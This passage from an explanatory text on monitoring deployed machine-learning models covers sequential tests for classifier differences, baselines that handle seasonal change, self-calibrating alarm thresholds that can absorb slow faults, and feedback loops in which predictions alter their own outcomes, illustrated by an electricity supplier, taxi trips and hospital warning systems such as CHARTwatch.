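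For each new message, the test works as follows:

1. Find the past messages that most resemble it.
2. Measure how the two classifiers' outputs differed on those messages.
3. Bet that the new pair of outputs will differ in the same way, with a larger stake if such bets have paid off on similar messages.
4. Raise an alarm when the accumulated wealth reaches 1/α.

If the two responses have the same conditional distribution, the bet's expected gain is zero given the past. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most α, without any assumption of independence. However, Zheng and Zhang's proof that the test will eventually detect a difference assumes that responses at different times are independent once the inputs are known, that dependence between inputs fades quickly, and that the difference between the responses persists.

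If the current response depends on earlier ones, the operator can include recent inputs and responses when searching for similar cases. In one simulation, adding ten steps of history turned a single input into 31 numbers. Close matches become harder to find as more numbers are included, so evidence can accumulate more slowly. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, but Zheng and Zhang have no proof of detection for this version.

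In simulations with 500 runs of up to 4,000 cases, the test rarely raised false alarms. The version that combines several neighbourhood sizes did so in at most 3.8% of runs in each of four kinds of changing data and two kinds of dependent data. In the changing data, one of the two responses came to depend up to 50% more strongly on the inputs after case 500. The test detected the resulting difference between the responses in 98.8% of runs when the change was abrupt and permanent, 89.6% when it was gradual, 53.6% when it was temporary and 24.6% when it came and went in cycles.

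SCPT tests for any difference, including a harmless one. Two classifiers that each get 8% of messages wrong would fail the test if they made their mistakes on different messages. In a comparison of a cheap temperature sensor with a professional one, the test raised an alarm after 14 readings, although the sensors typically differed by only about 0.2 °C. An operator who accepts a 2-point rise in risk would need a different test.

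The method can also check a single model by comparing real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the model's predicted distribution. Zheng and Zhang did this with New York taxi trips from January 2015. A model that predicted destinations from the pick-up location alone set off an alarm after 75 trips, less than an hour into monitoring. Its average predicted distance for the whole day was almost exactly right, but it predicted an average of 2.5 km for trips between midnight and 6 a.m., when the real average was 3.0 km, and it overestimated daytime distances.

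Adding the time of day and the day of the week to the model prevented an alarm for more than four days. Conditioning on the pick-up location had not been enough to account for the daily cycle, so the model itself had to include the variables that caused it. The first alarm for the improved model, which had no information about the weather, came after 16,955 trips, on the morning of a snowstorm.

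## When normal conditions do not stay fixed

Zheng and Zhang's improved taxi model set off an alarm in a snowstorm, although New York has snow most winters. An operator who runs a monitor for years can't treat every such change as a fault. The electricity supplier's classifier does worse in winter, when storms bring more urgent messages. The supplier also takes on customers in new regions, who write about different problems. Whenever the supplier retrains the classifier, the new version produces different scores, so the old alarm threshold no longer fits. Operators therefore update the monitor's reference, but each update can include a fault in the data that the monitor treats as normal.

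### Fixed, rolling and seasonal baselines

Suppose the supplier's error rate averaged 8% last year, with a peak of 11% in early January and a low of 5% in early July. This year the cycle continues, but the classifier also gets worse by 0.2 percentage points a month. The table compares this year's error rate with a fixed baseline (last year's average), a rolling baseline (the average over the previous month) and a seasonal baseline (the same date last year). It leaves out sampling noise.

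| Start of | Error rate this year | Gap to fixed baseline | Gap to rolling baseline | Gap to seasonal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11.0% | +3.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| April | 8.6% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| July | 6.2% | −1.8 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| October | 9.8% | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Next January | 13.4% | +5.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the fixed baseline triggers an alarm in January, before the decline begins. It would trigger alarms for about three months every winter even if the classifier never got worse. In July it hides the decline, because the error rate is below the yearly average.

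The gap from the rolling baseline never exceeds 0.9 points, and most of that comes from the normal autumn rise. The decline adds only 0.1 points, because the baseline is on average half a month old. It would still add 0.1 points after ten years, by which time the error rate would have risen by 24 points.

The decline is clear against the seasonal baseline and exceeds the tolerance after ten months. However, this baseline assumes that the seasons repeat, and the gap could be wrong by up to 1.6 points if winter conditions arrived a month early. It also needs many labels. Comparing one week's 200 labels with 200 from a year earlier gives a gap with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, which falls to about 0.8 if the supplier pools 13 weeks from each year.

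The supplier also shouldn't replace the seasonal baseline every year. If it did, the gap from a decline of 0.15 points a month would never exceed 1.8 points, however long the decline lasted. After retraining, the supplier can run the new classifier on last year's labeled messages to get a new seasonal baseline. It has to leave out any messages it used for training, or the baseline will be too low.

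### A threshold that sets itself

Without labels, an operator might monitor a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty about each message, and let the alarm threshold follow the data. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple rule of this kind:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α)

Here qₜ is the threshold at step t, and eₜ is 1 if the score exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The target alarm rate is α, and the gain η sets how fast the threshold adapts. With a gain of 0.01 and a target of 5%, every alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and every step without an alarm lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one step in 20 triggers an alarm. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced in 2021, applies the same update to a confidence level.

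Rearranging the rule gives eₜ − α = (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)/η. Adding up this equation over T steps cancels every threshold except the first and the last, because each of the others appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves

number of alarms − αT = (last threshold − first threshold)/η

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the right-hand side is limited too, so the average alarm rate approaches 5%. This false-alarm guarantee follows from the update rule alone, so it holds whether or not the model has a fault.

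Suppose a fault permanently raises every score by 1. The threshold eventually settles 1 higher than it otherwise would, which takes 1/0.01 = 100 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to 5%, even though the fault is still there. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about three-quarters of the extra alarms come in the first 1,000 steps. Atarmla proves that the total number of extra alarms doesn't depend on the noise or on how long the fault lasts.

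If the fault instead raises the scores by 0.0001 per step, the threshold has to rise at the same average speed. The alarm rate is then 5% + 0.0001/0.01 = 6%. It stays at 6% from step 10,000, when the scores have risen by 1, to step one million, when they have risen by 100. The alarm rate approaches 100% only if the scores rise by at least 0.0095 per step, which is the most the threshold can rise in one step.

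Atarmla simulated both kinds of fault with a gain of 0.05 and a target of 10%. A sudden step of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate in a moving window to 26%, while a slow ramp to eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

An operator could still look for a small, lasting excess of alarms. The alarm rate varies less than it would if the alarms were independent, because a run of alarms raises the threshold and makes further alarms less likely. By Atarmla's formulas, assuming normal noise, a detector that allows for this needs a window of about 2,000 steps to find the ramp of 0.0001 at three standard deviations, while one that treats the alarms as independent needs about 4,300. For a ramp ten times slower, the first needs about 20,000 steps and the second about 430,000. Either detector would also flag harmless drift of the same speed.

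A lower gain makes faults more visible but causes more false alarms after harmless changes. With a gain of 0.001, the step of height 1 would cause 1,000 extra alarms, and so would a retraining that raised all scores by 1.

### How tolerated drift hides faults

Suppose a monitor must tolerate any harmless drift that starts at zero and moves the scores by at most v per step, up or down. For every such drift, its chance of raising an alarm must stay at or below 5%. Atarmla proves that such a monitor can't reliably detect a fault F that starts at zero and changes by at most 2v per step. The proof compares two situations:

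- The fault F is present, and a harmless drift of −F/2 offsets half of it. The scores shift by F/2.
- There is no fault, and a harmless drift of +F/2 shifts the scores by F/2.

Both drifts change by at most v per step, so the monitor must tolerate both. The scores have the same distribution with and without the fault, so the chance of an alarm, which is at most 5% without the fault, is also at most 5% with it. More data or a better test can't change this. If the monitor tolerates 0.1 points a week, a fault that grows by 0.2 points a week could reach 10.4 points in a year and be no more likely to cause an alarm than harmless drift.

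This is a worst case, because a fault with a speed between v and 2v can escape detection in this way only if harmless drift offsets enough of it. A fault no faster than v looks exactly like tolerated drift, even if nothing else changes.

The proof assumes that faults and drifts add to the scores, so a fault that makes the scores more variable could still be detectable. The proof also requires the false-alarm limit to hold for every tolerated drift, a requirement that many e-processes would also have to meet. An operator who knows that some drifts are very unlikely could accept more false alarms under those drifts and detect more faults.

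A self-calibrating threshold can set v without the operator choosing it. If the supplier accepts any alarm rate from 4% to 6% as normal, a threshold with a gain of 0.01 tolerates drifts of up to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per step. If all further checks must also treat those drifts as normal, they can miss faults of up to 0.0002 per step.

Atarmla links this result to *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, in which Hong (2026) added drift to the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots. Detectors missed nearly all drifts below a certain speed and caught nearly all above it. But Hong's detectors used a fixed baseline from before the drift, so their thresholds did not adapt to it. They may instead have missed the slow drifts because these did not stand out from the noise within the 700 steps of each test.

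Hong's experiments also show that a fixed baseline doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. At one drift speed, a one-legged robot fell after an average of 25 steps, before any detector reacted. No detector found drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle, but this drift never moved the readings by more than 0.5, so the result may not hold for larger seasonal swings.

### What outside information adds

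True labels can distinguish the two situations in the proof if the fault affects the risk and the harmless drift does not. If the fault has raised the classifier's error rate from 8% to 14%, experts checking 500 randomly chosen messages would find about 70 mistakes instead of 40, far more than chance would explain.

Labels show that the risk has risen but not why. If the supplier accepts seasonal changes in the error rate itself, it can mistake a slow decline in performance for an unusual season, so it also needs other information, such as weather records. But if it treats every rise above the tolerance as harmful, whatever the cause, labels are enough.

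*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) explains that changes with different causes can produce similar distributions of inputs and correct outputs. In one example, doctors give a treatment mostly to severely ill patients. If the severity of patients' illness changes, the observed relation between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before. Someone who sees only treatments and recoveries could wrongly conclude that the treatment has become less effective.

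### When the model changes its own data

A model's decisions can also change the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift in response to deployment. Retraining adapts the model to the new data, but deploying the retrained model can shift the data again.

Suppose the supplier publishes its forecast of peak demand, and customers save more electricity when the forecast is higher. Actual demand, in megawatts, is 150 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 120 leads to a demand of 90. If the supplier retrains the model to predict 90, demand rises to 105. Further retraining brings demand to 97.5, then 101.25, and the forecasts settle at 100. A monitor could report a shift after every retraining, although customers respond to forecasts in the same way throughout.

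If customers reacted more strongly, so that demand was 220 minus 1.2 times the forecast, the swings would grow. The same first forecast of 120 would lead to a demand of 76, then about 129, then about 65. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard proofs that retraining converges require the data to respond weakly to the model, relative to the curvature of the model's loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it. A stable model isn't necessarily performatively optimal, which means having the lowest risk on the data that its own use produces.

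*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes several other feedback loops. Decisions can change which groups appear in the data and which cases become training examples, a source of the selective labels discussed earlier. People can also adapt to the model. If customers learned that the word "sparks" brings an engineer quickly, some would use it in routine messages.

### Why a useful model can look inaccurate

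A prediction can also change the outcome that later serves as its label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without an alert. A model flags 150 patients, including 70 of those 100. Treatment then prevents half of the 70 deteriorations.

| Measure | Without treatment prompted by alerts | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 70 of 150 (47%) | 35 of 150 (23%) |
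| Deteriorating patients who were flagged | 70 of 100 (70%) | 35 of 65 (54%) |

The alerts are equally good in both columns, but the model looks much worse when treatment works. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations of this effect. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 points, treatment pushed measured precision about 65% below its true value and measured recall about 40% below its true value.

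The size of this bias can also change over time. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a hospital warning system that clinicians used more or less depending on their earlier experience with it. If growing trust raised the share of prevented deteriorations in the example from 50% to 70%, measured precision would fall from 23% to 14%. This would look like a decline in the model, even though the drop came from the hospital using it better.

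The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining on their deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

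Good measured performance therefore doesn't show that a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die sooner, even though these patients benefit most from the treatment.

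Suppose, for example, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that with treatment 40% of them survive six months, compared with 70% of the other patients. If those with fast-growing tumours went untreated and their survival fell to 20%, average survival would fall from 55% to 45%, but the model's AUROC would rise from 0.65 to 0.75. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and is therefore useless for treatment decisions.

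### A hospital warning system in service

CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on an alert when they agreed with it.

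Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining on data that the alerts had altered. They tried different rates at which an alert saved the patient, and 10% was the closest to the hospital's experience. They estimated that each retraining would reduce CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. These losses were simulated, unlike the clinicians' responses to alerts, which the survey measured.

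In simulations by Vaid and colleagues (2023), a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90%, HealthDay reports.

Colacci and colleagues found that retraining without the flagged patients who did not deteriorate may reduce the damage. But this also removes false alarms, meaning patients who would not have deteriorated even without treatment. In the earlier example, the only flagged patients left would be the 35 who deteriorated, so the retrained model could learn that such patients always deteriorate, when only 47% would without treatment.

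### Measuring and correcting feedback

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing for feedback by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If a bad outcome follows 10% of one kind of prediction and 8% of the other, the paper's formula gives a sample size of about 1,570 people per group. At that size, the expected difference is exactly at the threshold of significance, so the test would detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 3,200 people per group. Random predictions could harm patients, though they may be acceptable for a film recommender.

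Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 35 prevented deteriorations to the 35 observed ones restores precision to 47%. If the estimate were 28, precision would come out at 42%, so an error in the estimated treatment effect could look like a decline in the model's performance. The estimate also assumes that the analyst has accounted for every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, which no one can confirm from the data.

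A hospital can't make such a correction unless it knows which patients the alerts affected. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track those patients.

### Frozen references and unadapted copies

A frozen reference set, like the one Kuang and Xia use, keeps the evidence of a change from fading. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tested monitors with a growing reference set, only a small fraction of runs detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%, even when some normal data came before the shift.

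In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) compare every new score with a fixed reference set and keep starting new bets, so a long normal period hardly slows detection. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods. It can't detect very small shifts because it has to allow for error in the reference set. With 1,000 reference cases and a standard 95% error band, the average new score has to move from the 50th percentile to above about the 54th or below about the 46th before the bets can be expected to gain.

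Monitoring against a frozen set also flags every lasting change as a fault, even a normal seasonal change such as the start of winter. The supplier could freeze a separate set for each season, but it would still have to decide which changes in customers or products justify a new set.

An unadapted copy of the model shows how much change retraining has hidden, as the original forecaster did in the earlier study of dependent errors. Suppose the current classifier has a 9% error rate, while the original, which started at 8%, now gets 14% of the same messages wrong. The data have become much harder for the original, and retraining has offset most of the increase in error. The comparison needs no extra labels, because the same correct answers can be used to score both versions. But feedback can still affect the comparison, because the current model's decisions also influence the outcomes used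 to judge the copy.

### Audits and a cap on baseline movement

Scheduled labeled audits provide evidence even when the monitor raises no alarm, but they need enough cases to detect a slow decline. With 500 labels in each of two Januaries, the difference between the error rates has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an audit could easily miss the 2.4-point decline in the example. With 2,600 labels each time, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points.

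If the model influences outcomes, an unbiased audit may require withholding its output from some randomly chosen cases. Ansari and colleagues warn that this could put patients at risk. In the hospital example, estimating the model's precision with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points would require withholding about 100 alerts. About 23 of the patients affected would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it. For a routine business forecast, such an audit may do little harm.

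A cap on total baseline movement limits how large a fault can become before the monitor stops adapting to it. Suppose the supplier lets its self-calibrating threshold move by at most 1 from a frozen starting point. The ramp of 0.0001 per step reaches the cap after about 10,000 steps. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the alarm rate then climbs from 6% to about 26% over the next 10,000 steps. Random fluctuations in the threshold have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so they would rarely reach the cap.

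Harmless drift can hide faults that move at up to twice the tolerated speed, and the same reasoning applies to their size. If the monitor tolerates harmless drift only up to a total of 1, drift can hide a fault in this way only while the fault is no larger than 2. Without a cap on total drift, the size of a fault that can be hidden this way has no limit.

The cap should apply to the threshold's net distance from its starting point after removing the seasonal cycle. Otherwise, a normal winter could push the threshold to the cap. Resetting the starting point after every retraining would defeat the cap's purpose, since five resets would let the threshold move by 1 five more times. The supplier should therefore run a labeled audit when the threshold reaches the cap, and move the starting point only if the audit shows that the risk is still within the tolerance.
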